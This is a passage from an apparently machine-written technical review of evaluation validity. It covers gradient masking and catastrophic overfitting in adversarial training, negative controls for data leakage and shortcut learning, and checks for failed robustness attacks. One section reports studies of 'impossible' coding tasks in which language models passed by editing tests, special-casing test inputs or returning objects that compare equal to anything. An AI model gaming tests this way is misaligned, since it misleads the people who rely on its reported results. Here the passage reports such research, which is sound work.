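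| FGSM repeated in small steps | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training raised accuracy by 44 points against the one-step attack and by less than one point against the many-step version. The one-step attack underestimated the trained model's risk by at least 72 points (the model's obscurity to that attack), even though the attack never used the true label. Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure themselves. They also found that adversarial images from many-step attacks seldom fool other models, which they thought might protect the model from attackers who can't see its parameters.

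Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, questioned the explanation of the leak. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial images from the least-likely attack, which doesn't use the true label. The network still scored 95.2% on FGSM images with $\epsilon$ at 16, above its clean accuracy of 92.3%. Its training included no FGSM images, so it couldn't have learned from them to infer the label from the perturbation.

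They looked instead at how the gradient changes as an image is perturbed. In their adversarially trained networks, the gradients at the original image and the FGSM image became slightly negatively correlated when $\epsilon$ was between about 1 and 3. FGSM takes its whole step in the original direction, so it can pass a peak in the loss, after which a larger step makes the image easier to classify.

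This doesn't rule out leakage, because the FGSM attack in the test still used true labels. With the label-free attack, the same network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy, as one would expect if labels had leaked. But the ridge could also let an attack raise the accuracy of a model that has never learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

Na and colleagues argue that this is not gradient masking because the model still exposes its gradient and only distorts it along the direction of the attack. But the distortion does hide adversarial examples from a one-step attack. Repeating FGSM in small steps found them, and cut the network's accuracy to 9.2% with $\epsilon$ at only 4.

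### Training that weakens its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training would lead to masking. Adversarial training is meant to minimize the worst-case loss, but one-step training minimizes the loss on whatever image the attack produces:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y)\big]$$

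The parameters $\theta$ affect this loss in two ways. They determine how the model classifies the attacked image $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ and, through the gradient, they also determine which image the attack produces. Training can therefore reach a low loss by making the model robust:

$$\ell(m_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y)\ \approx\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(m_\theta(x+\delta), y)\ \approx\ 0$$

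or by making the attack weak:

$$\ell(m_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(m_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

The training loss is low in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues compare the weak-attack solution to *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

They tested this account on the ImageNet model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the label-free attack. If the model had only learned to recognize the attack's mark, images made by attacking it should still have fooled other networks, which had not learned to recognize that mark. Instead, the attack had become weaker in general. Images made from the adversarially trained model gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for images made from an ordinary Inception v3.

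Other measurements support this. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained model had a larger gradient than the ordinary one, but its loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient there poorly predicted the loss further away.

Tramèr and colleagues then designed an attack that takes a small random step to escape the sharply curved region before its one gradient step. It raised the model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the model's own gradient. The defense also failed to provide the hoped-for protection against attackers without access to the model. One-step images made from Inception v4 gave the defended model an error rate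 of 36.3%, higher than the 26.6% from the same attack with full access.

Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem. A digit classifier trained that way had over 90% accuracy against the new attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

Their remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, takes some of the attacked training images from other models whose parameters stay fixed, so training can't weaken those attacks. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under attacks from models not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way placed first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers couldn't see the models. When attackers had full access to the model, however, many-step attacks succeeded about as often as before.

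Gradient masking became a standard explanation for the apparent robustness of single-step adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes early adversarial training as a defense that researchers soon showed to depend on gradient masking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The masking develops during FGSM training. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM and PGD attacks raise the loss by similar amounts at first, but a large gap opens later. In PGD training, the gap stays small throughout. An FGSM-trained model therefore seems to gain some real robustness and then lose it.

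In *catastrophic overfitting*, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a few training iterations, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon$ at 8. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD, which is 1 when the directions are identical, fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

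Using more steps doesn't guarantee that a test will detect the collapse. Afterward, accuracy was up to 86% under three-step PGD, while ten-step PGD defeated the model. Pan calls gradient masking the end state of the collapse. The training attack no longer has any effect, so the model is effectively training on unaltered images.

Pan also kept a running average of the model's parameters, and the averaged model stayed robust during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' argument that the training loss is nearly the same for a robust model as for one that has disabled the attack.

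### Easy features

If the training loss is almost the same either way, something else must explain why training ends up at the masked solution. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, suspected that networks prefer features that are easy to learn, and tested this by adding such features to CIFAR-10. To each photograph $x$ they added a faint pattern $v(y)$ that identified its category:

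$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Every pixel of $v(y)$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so $\beta$ sets the pattern's strength. FGSM training on the original photographs doesn't collapse at $\epsilon = 4$ or $6$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\epsilon$, the patterns made little difference. When it was much larger, the network became robust by relying on the patterns, since an attacker couldn't erase them. When $\beta$ was close to $\epsilon$, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

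To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on photographs with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with patterns from other categories. A network trained without attacks was almost perfect with the right patterns and almost always wrong with the wrong ones, so it had ignored the photographs. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one for about eight passes through the data, then collapsed to behaving like the network trained without attacks.

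Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose the following sequence. To resist attacks, the network must combine the easy patterns with harder features of the photographs, which makes the loss more curved. PGD training limits this curvature, but FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear, so at some point it stops working. The network is then no longer forced to use the harder features, and it drops them.

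A control experiment supports the claim about curvature. The researchers first removed everything from the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, so the network didn't have to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and training didn't collapse at any of the strengths they tried.

This is strong evidence that an easy feature can cause the collapse, because the researchers added the feature themselves. The evidence from ordinary photographs is more mixed. Curvature rises in a similar way, and filtering fine detail out of CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0% to 47.0% at $\epsilon = 8$, close to the 49.7% from PGD training. But the same filter didn't help at $\epsilon = 16$.

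In one case, the masking went beyond one-step attacks. After the collapse on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, with patterns added to the images, PGD failed to find adversarial examples, though AutoAttack found them.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for the shortcut inside the network. They deleted parameters from the first five layers of a collapsed CIFAR-10 model. Deleting small parameters had almost no effect, but deleting the largest 10% cut accuracy under FGSM by 22% and raised accuracy under PGD, though only to 2.65%. The same deletion in later layers had less effect. They concluded that certain large parameters in the early layers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which stop one-step attacks without making the model robust.

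The deletions show that the large parameters help the model resist FGSM. They are much weaker evidence that those parameters kept the model from being robust. At the same $\epsilon$ of 16, PGD training gives about 22% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is usually a harder test than PGD, so 2.65% is a very partial recovery. Lin and colleagues also didn't identify a cue in the images that the shortcut uses. Their training method, which perturbs the parameters most strongly in the early layers, raised one FGSM variant's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 15.7%, but it may work by smoothing the loss in general.

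### Label information again

Some recent explanations of the collapse return to leakage. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that FGSM's perturbations after the collapse look meaningless but contain information about the label, and that this information comes to dominate the model's predictions. Its test runs FGSM on each image with a randomly chosen label. If the model then predicts the random label, the prediction must come from the perturbation rather than the original image. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) links the collapse to attacks on images that the model already misclassifies. In the original ImageNet experiment, FGSM must have corrected the model's predictions on images of this kind.

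In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer whenever a certain mark appears. They suspected that FGSM's changes to images of one category share a pattern that acts as the mark, so they penalized shared patterns during training. With $\epsilon$ at 16, the CIFAR-10 model trained without the penalty ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. With the penalty, the accuracies were 44.2% and 34.0%.

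The penalty prevented the collapse, but it also makes the attack more varied, and that alone might be sufficient even if no labels were leaking. Zhao and colleagues' measurements show that the changes for different categories overlap completely after the collapse. For one of their two training methods, they say the category-specific part contributes only marginally. They did find unusually large parameters in collapsed models, as Lin and colleagues had, and penalizing these parameters also prevented the collapse.

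### Current training methods

Most remedies that *SORA* (2026) surveys change the training attack, for example by adding random noise or adapting the step size, or add a penalty to the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and replace the loss. If $f$ stands for the model's scores before softmax, their loss is

$$\ell(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^{T}\nabla_f \ell(f(x)) + \tfrac14\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

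This loss is never lower than the ordinary loss on the attacked image. Its last term grows with any change in the scores, even one that favours the right answer, so a model gains less from an attack that helps it. Adding this loss to existing fast methods reportedly improves robustness, but it can only penalize the changes that the attack finds. If the attack stops affecting the model's scores, the formula reduces to the loss on the unaltered image.

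Pan's method also penalizes differences between the scores for original and attacked images. After every pass through the data, it tests the model with ten-step PGD and returns to the averaged parameters if accuracy has dropped by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon$ at 8, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. NuAT, the best earlier fast method in the comparison, reached 50.10%, followed by LIET (2025), which tries to eliminate label information, at 49.99%. The best version of PGD training reached 50.49% but takes several times as much computation as the fast methods.

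Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, though Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The check can also fail, since one run kept a high PGD score on the validation images after losing its robustness on the test set.

### Whether the diagnoses compete

The three diagnoses mostly explain different parts of the same failure. A preference for easy features plausibly explains why training drifts away from a robust solution. The resulting curvature masks the gradient, so the one-step attack stops finding adversarial examples that a longer search can find. Masking accounts for most of the false score, since it explains how a model can have 73.9% accuracy against a one-step attack but 1.5% against a many-step attack.

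Gradient masking alone can't raise a score above clean accuracy, because even a completely ineffective attack only leaves accuracy unchanged. The attack in the first ImageNet experiment must therefore have helped the model gain the extra 10 to 12 points, either by leaking the label or by overshooting a ridge in the loss. Leakage was diagnosed first because a score above clean accuracy is easy to notice, but that excess was the smaller part of the error.

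The accounts conflict over what information a collapsed model gets from the attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM's changes become noisy after the collapse and no longer line up with the patterns the network relies on. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* and Zhao and colleagues hold that the changes carry label information. Both could be right, since a network may be able to use a pattern that looks like noise to people. The random-label test addresses this most directly, because a weak attack would leave the model's predictions unchanged, whereas label information in the changes would shift them towards the random label.

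With the added patterns, the failure is clearly a shortcut, because researchers know what the cue is and can reverse it. The label fits ordinary photographs less well, because nobody has isolated the cue there and the "shortcut" may only be a way of defeating FGSM.

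## Checks that should fail: removing the legitimate signal

Kurakin and colleagues noticed label leaking because their model did better under attack than on clean images, which should not happen in a sound test. Researchers can set up a similar check on purpose by removing something a model legitimately needs and then testing it. If the model still beats chance, part of its score comes from something other than the intended ability.

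### Shuffled labels

The most general negative control removes the connection between inputs and answers. A researcher shuffles the training labels, retrains the model and tests it as before. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends this when a score looks too high. The AUC should be near 0.5. If it is much higher, information about the answers is still reaching the model, or the training or evaluation code contains an error.

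Shuffling the labels exposes different leaks depending on when the evaluator does it. Suppose a lab picks the genes that best track a disease across all patients and only then splits the data. If the evaluator shuffles the training labels after that, the model learns nothing useful and scores at chance, although the leak is still there. If she shuffles everyone's labels first and repeats the whole procedure, the lab's method will pick genes that happen to match the shuffled labels in both the training and test patients, and the score will stay above chance.

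*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software for finding data leakage in biomedical studies. One demonstration uses 40 simulated patients with three measurements each, and the inputs are mostly noise. A sound analysis gives an AUC of 0.54. Adding a column with each patient's average outcome raises it to 0.92. Shuffling the outcomes after computing that column would lower the AUC to about 0.5 and hide the leak. Shuffling them before computing the column would give an AUC of about 0.81 (if half the outcomes are positive), because each average includes the outcome the model has to predict.

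Duplicates are harder to expose this way. A copy of a test photograph in the training set normally has the same label as the original, so a model that memorizes the copy gets the original right. The shuffle gives the copy its own random label, and the model then does no better than chance on the original. To expose the duplicates, the researcher would have to give all copies of a photograph the same random label. If 20% of the test items then had copies in the training set and the model memorized them, it would score 60% on a yes-or-no task instead of 50%. But she would already need to know which items are duplicates, and could just delete them.

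| Flaw | Shuffling the training labels just before fitting | Shuffling all labels first and repeating every step |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features on all the data | Chance | Above chance |
| A column computed from the outcomes | Chance | Above chance |
| Duplicates | Chance | Chance, unless copies share a label |
| A record of drugs that doctors prescribe after the diagnosis | Chance | Chance |
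| Marks that identify a hospital | Chance | Chance |

The drug record and the hospital marks predict the true labels but not the shuffled ones, so this control can't detect them, or shortcuts in general. A version that needs less compute, which keeps the trained model and shuffles only the test labels, is even weaker. Every model's score drops to chance, and the size of the drop shows only that the model's predictions were related to the true labels, which holds for both skilled and leaky models.

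It's usually better to look for duplicates directly. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) does this for the UCR archive, a collection of time-series classification datasets, by computing a fingerprint of each series and comparing the fingerprints across the split. It also checks whether series from the same subject, device or recording session appear on both sides, and marks a dataset as "unknown" if the documentation doesn't make this clear. Exact fingerprints miss near-copies. Korkmaz notes that to find those, researchers have to choose how to represent the items and how similar two items must be to count as a match.

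### Partial inputs

To look for shortcuts, a researcher can remove a part of every input that should be necessary for the task, leave the labels unchanged, and train a new model on what is left.

Language inference suits this check well because each item has two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. In SNLI, a benchmark of about 570,000 such pairs, a model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences. A model that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than always giving the most common answer, which is right 34% of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave only the hypothesis to a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words,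 and it scored 67%. On MNLI it scored 52% to 54%, where the most common answer would have scored 35%.

The cue comes from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each of the three answers. For a contradiction, they often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping". For an implied sentence, they replaced a dog with an "animal" and a beach with "outdoors". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, such as catching a stick. The worked example in their instructions contained "animals", "outdoors" and the stick. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can also do well on the hypothesis alone when a language model wrote it.

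With photographs, the equivalent is to remove the object and keep the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Models trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks of picture and video questions. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. That ratio overstates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with images and 25% by guessing among four options would keep half its accuracy. Some of the medical questions also describe the patient, which could legitimately help a doctor.

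Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The result of such a test also depends on the prompt. The models did markedly worse when they were told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was removed without comment. In the second case, they often described an image that didn't exist. Testers who ask for guesses can therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) notes that a model tested without further training may not have learned the regularities of a particular test. It recommends that designers fit a simple model to the text of part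 of the test set, try it on the rest, and rotate the parts until every question has a score. Designers can audit the data this way before release, without using the models that people will later compare.

In some benchmarks, a model can score well without using most of the input. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed task and names the step where the agent went wrong. In one of them, τ-bench, only 11.1% of the failures had a decisive step that a replay could confirm. When few failures have such a step, the label nearly always marks the point where the agent gave up, so always picking the last step is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, the accuracy of position-based rules fell to near chance.

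A dataset can still contain a shortcut when models score poorly on partial inputs. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together reveal the answer, but neither does alone, so they don't help a model given only one sentence. A model given both sentences can get every answer right without understanding either.

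Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, a net gain of 15% of the items it had previously missed. Given only the word "camera" from the premise, for example, it correctly judged that "The young boy is crying" was a contradiction, probably because the children in captions that mention cameras are usually smiling. They regard the extra noun as useless to a person. I doubt this is always true, since a person could make the same guess about cameras, though that wouldn't involve reading the premise either.

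### Breaking the cue

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists but not that models use it. To test whether they do, researchers keep the task and change the items so that the cue gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues did this with their sentence pairs about lawyers and judges, and BERT did much worse than guessing.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) reached a more favourable result for a different cue. They took items that simple models could solve, half from SNLI and half from a related task, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox in a green field, and in the new one she rides it through the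 Sahara. A model that uses only the hypothesis will give the same answer both times. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, mostly changed its answer correctly. The 600 items include eight kinds of change, and RoBERTa's accuracy was between 75% and 90% on seven of them.

On the eighth, where the answer changed from neutral to implied, accuracy was only 42%, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70%. Their main conclusion, that a model can learn to use the premise even when it could do well on the training data without it, still stands. This doesn't conflict with what McCoy and colleagues found. A model can avoid relying on the cue in the hypothesis's wording and still rely on overlap between the two sentences, so each cue needs its own test.

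Gururangan and colleagues retested three leading models on the "hard" SNLI items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, and the best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. They took this as evidence that the models relied heavily on the hypothesis's wording. But on these items the wording tends to suggest the wrong answer, so a model that gave it even a little weight would lose accuracy, and the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero. The items may also be harder for other reasons.

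Editing items can lower accuracy by itself, so a cue-breaking test needs a comparison group of items that are edited but keep the cue. Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, got 96.2% of the original photographs right, 82.3% of those with a new background from the same category, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random category. The clumsy pasting probably explains most of the 20-point drop from the originals, and the misleading background accounts for the 6-point difference between the two edited sets.

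A second ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet photographs from the nine categories, lost 14.3 points in the same comparison. It also chose the correct category for 43.6% of the backgrounds shown without an object, compared with 17.8% for the first network. Both networks had seen photographs with informative backgrounds in training, but the second relied on the backgrounds far more, and Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why.

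### Implausible targets

Researchers can also leave the input intact and train a model to predict something the input shouldn't reveal. A team led by Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The networks had picked up on cues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic, and could also predict the year an image was taken.

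We should expect an AUC of 0.5 only if knee anatomy is unrelated to beer drinking. Men and women have somewhat different knees and may drink different amounts, and the same goes for older and younger patients, so some of the 0.73 could come from anatomy. The warning for a study of knee disease is much the same either way, because a network can find information in the images that has nothing to do with the disease. The researchers add that a network that can learn such a cue doesn't necessarily do so when trained for another task.

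The researchers also tried to remove the cues, with little success. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, co-author Brandon Hill says that when they stopped a network from learning one cue, it would "instead learn another it previously ignored". A lower score after removing one cue therefore doesn't mean that the remaining score comes from the legitimate signal.

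Deleting data can create a new cue. Removing every SNLI contradiction that contains the word "no" would leave the word mostly in implied and neutral hypotheses, and models could learn that instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the three answers. Xiao and colleagues did something similar with photographs by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. When shown only backgrounds, it chose the right label for just 15% of them. On images with random backgrounds, it scored 17.3 points higher than an ordinarily trained network, but it did somewhat worse on unedited photographs, where the background helps.

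### Tasks with no honest solution

Researchers can alter a programming benchmark so that no correct solution passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by using a language model to change the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. In a *one-off* task, one test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the right answer is 4. In a *conflicting* task, the tests demand two different results for the same input. The model being tested can read and edit the tests, but its instructions forbid editing them and tell it to stop and report any that are flawed. Any pass means that the model has violated the specification, so a model that follows its instructions scores 0%.

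GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of shorter, self-contained problems, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected value, or created an object that compares as equal to any text.

These cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. One of the looser prompts asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass under that prompt is weaker evidence of cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a problem and quit lowered its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

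Later studies have used the same method. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) gave ImpossibleBench problems to 20,111 agents and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified, so every agent had an honest alternative to cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All passes were on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheat more, but here Opus cheated much less than Sonnet.

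Zhong and colleagues checked that the altered SWE-bench tasks were impossible by confirming that the altered tests reject both the project's real fix and an empty change. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off tasks and 3.4% of conflicting tasks that failed this check. But a test file that doesn't run also rejects both, so passing the check doesn't show that a task is impossible for the intended reason. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the alteration had broken the test file in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. A model can't pass a broken file by returning the value the test expects, so these tasks probably made cheating look rarer than it was.

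A high cheating rate on impossible tasks also doesn't show how much of a model's ordinary score comes from cheating, since the model may solve a solvable task without cheating. But when Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts that automated monitors had flagged on the original, solvable tasks, with the tests visible, most involved cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures such cheating more directly. It keeps 89 command-line tasks solvable and gives the agent two detectable ways to cheat, by opening a hidden solution or by reading the tests. It can't detect other kinds of cheating, so its rates are a lower bound.

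### A negative control for a defense

A robustness test treats an attack's failure as evidence of robustness, so the natural negative control is an attack with no useful information. For PGD, a researcher could replace the sign of the gradient at each step with random +1s and −1s, and keep the same $\epsilon$ and number of steps. This attack should do little damage.

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on clean images, 89% under the uninformed attack and 60% under real PGD. The control has come out as it should, and it shows that PGD's gradients were useful and that random noise alone doesn't explain the damage. It doesn't show that PGD found most of the adversarial examples. If $f_0$ is the uninformed attack and $f$ is PGD, their measured risks in this case satisfy

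$$\hat{R}_{\text{adv}}(\theta, f_0)\ \le\ \hat{R}_{\text{adv}}(\theta, f)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

The control measures the quantity on the left, but a skeptic wants to know the gap on the right, which is PGD's obscurity. The control would give 89% whether true robust accuracy was 60% or 0%. Shuffling labels helps check a high accuracy score because it tests whether a model can succeed without the signal. With a high robustness score, the concern is that the attack was too weak, and removing its information makes it weaker still.

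An uninformed attack can fail against a model with no robustness. In the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, FGSM shifts the weighted sum of the 784 pixels by $784\,\epsilon m$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random changes mostly cancel out, so if the weights are of similar size, a random pattern typically shifts the sum by only $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon m = 28\,\epsilon m$. The best of 10,000 random patterns would shift it about a seventh as far as one FGSM step.

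A partial exception is when random search finds adversarial examples on images where the gradient attack found none. The gradient attack is then at fault, because both searched the same set of permitted changes. But if random search does poorly, as expected, we learn almost nothing about how strong the gradient attack is.

Negative controls are more useful for checking claims that an attack *succeeded*. A researcher can give harmless outputs to the model that judges jailbreaks and count how many it flags, or send unaltered images through a randomized defense and apply the same strict scoring rule. These controls reveal errors that make a defense look worse than it is.

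These checks can also expose leakage within a robustness test. For example, when Kurakin and colleagues kept the true label out of the one-step attack, the model no longer scored higher on adversarial examples than on clean ones. But the retrained model still failed against the many-step attack, so removing the leak had not made the one-step attack a stronger test.

The closest counterpart to an impossible coding task is an attack with no limit on how much it may change an image, as in the ballot study. That attack should have succeeded, and its failure exposed the error.

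## Checks that should succeed: planting what the search must find

The unlimited attack on the ballot classifiers was a positive control, since it searched for something that had to exist. If an attack fails such a test, its failures elsewhere are poor evidence of robustness.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a model's gradients are masked. Each conflicts with something that should be true of every model, so a tester can check for all five without knowing how robust the model really is.

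An attack with no limit on its changes should fool any classifier every time, because it can turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog. The true adversarial risk is then 100%, so any remaining accuracy is the amount by which the attack underestimates that risk (its obscurity).

An attack should also succeed more often as the limit grows. Every change that an attacker may make at $\epsilon = 4$ is still available at $\epsilon = 8$, so for any $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$

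$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_1}\ell(m_\theta(x+\delta), y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_2}\ell(m_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

Strictly, this only rules out a fall in the true risk. But the risk has to reach 100% eventually as the limit grows, so it is suspicious if a much larger limit hardly helps the attack.

The remaining signs come from comparing attacks. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so black-box attacks shouldn't do better, though they did against the ImageNet model that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Trying 100,000 or more random changes to an image shouldn't turn up an adversarial example if a gradient-based attack found none.

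Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not cover every case of masking. If the one-step, black-box and random attacks are all weak too, none of them will beat PGD. Searching with no limit on the size of the change is also easy, so success there doesn't show that the attack can find a small change that works.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for robustness tests in 2019, but researchers later found 13 newer defenses whose tests had overstated their robustness. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues say this happened partly because such advice is hard to apply by hand. They wrote software that checks a gradient-based attack for six faults.

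| Fault | What the indicator checks | When it signals a fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | The gradient at the original image | It is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | How much the attack's objective varies close to the image | It varies by 10% or more | EOT |
| The attack discards a success | Every image the attack tried | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one didn't | Return the best image |
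| The attack stops too early | Progress in the last 10 steps | It is 1% or more of all progress | More steps or larger ones |
| The attack targets a simplified model | The final image, on both models | It fools the simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defense |
| The attack gets stuck | An attack with no limit | It fails | Change the objective |

The two percentages come from simple formulas. Let $L$ be the attack's objective, which the attack tries to lower. To measure noise, the software picks 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image and computes

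$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where $L_0$ is the objective at the image and $L_i$ is its value at point $i$. If such tiny moves change the objective by 10%, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. To measure progress, let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the lowest value the attack has reached by step $i$ of $n$. The indicator is

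$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

A value of 1% or more means that the attack was still improving when it stopped.

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe how attack code can discard successful attacks. They found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The code returned the image from the last step, even if only an earlier step had produced an adversarial example. Anyone who used these libraries could therefore have counted a model as robust on an image where the attack had succeeded.

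A tester first checks ten images for missing or noisy gradients, because either fault would make the full attack pointless. After the attack, the tester checks for discarded successes, early stopping and simplified models. If these checks find no faults and the attack still fails, the tester tries an unlimited attack on ten images.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven published defenses, with 100 test images for each.

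| Defense | Main faults in the original attack | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanish in the softmax | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients, early stopping | 32% | 0% |
| An ensemble of diverse networks | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
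| A detector of adversarial examples | Tiny gradients, early stopping | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | An attack on the model without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| A network that can reject images | Early stopping, getting stuck in the "reject" answer | 75% | 3% |

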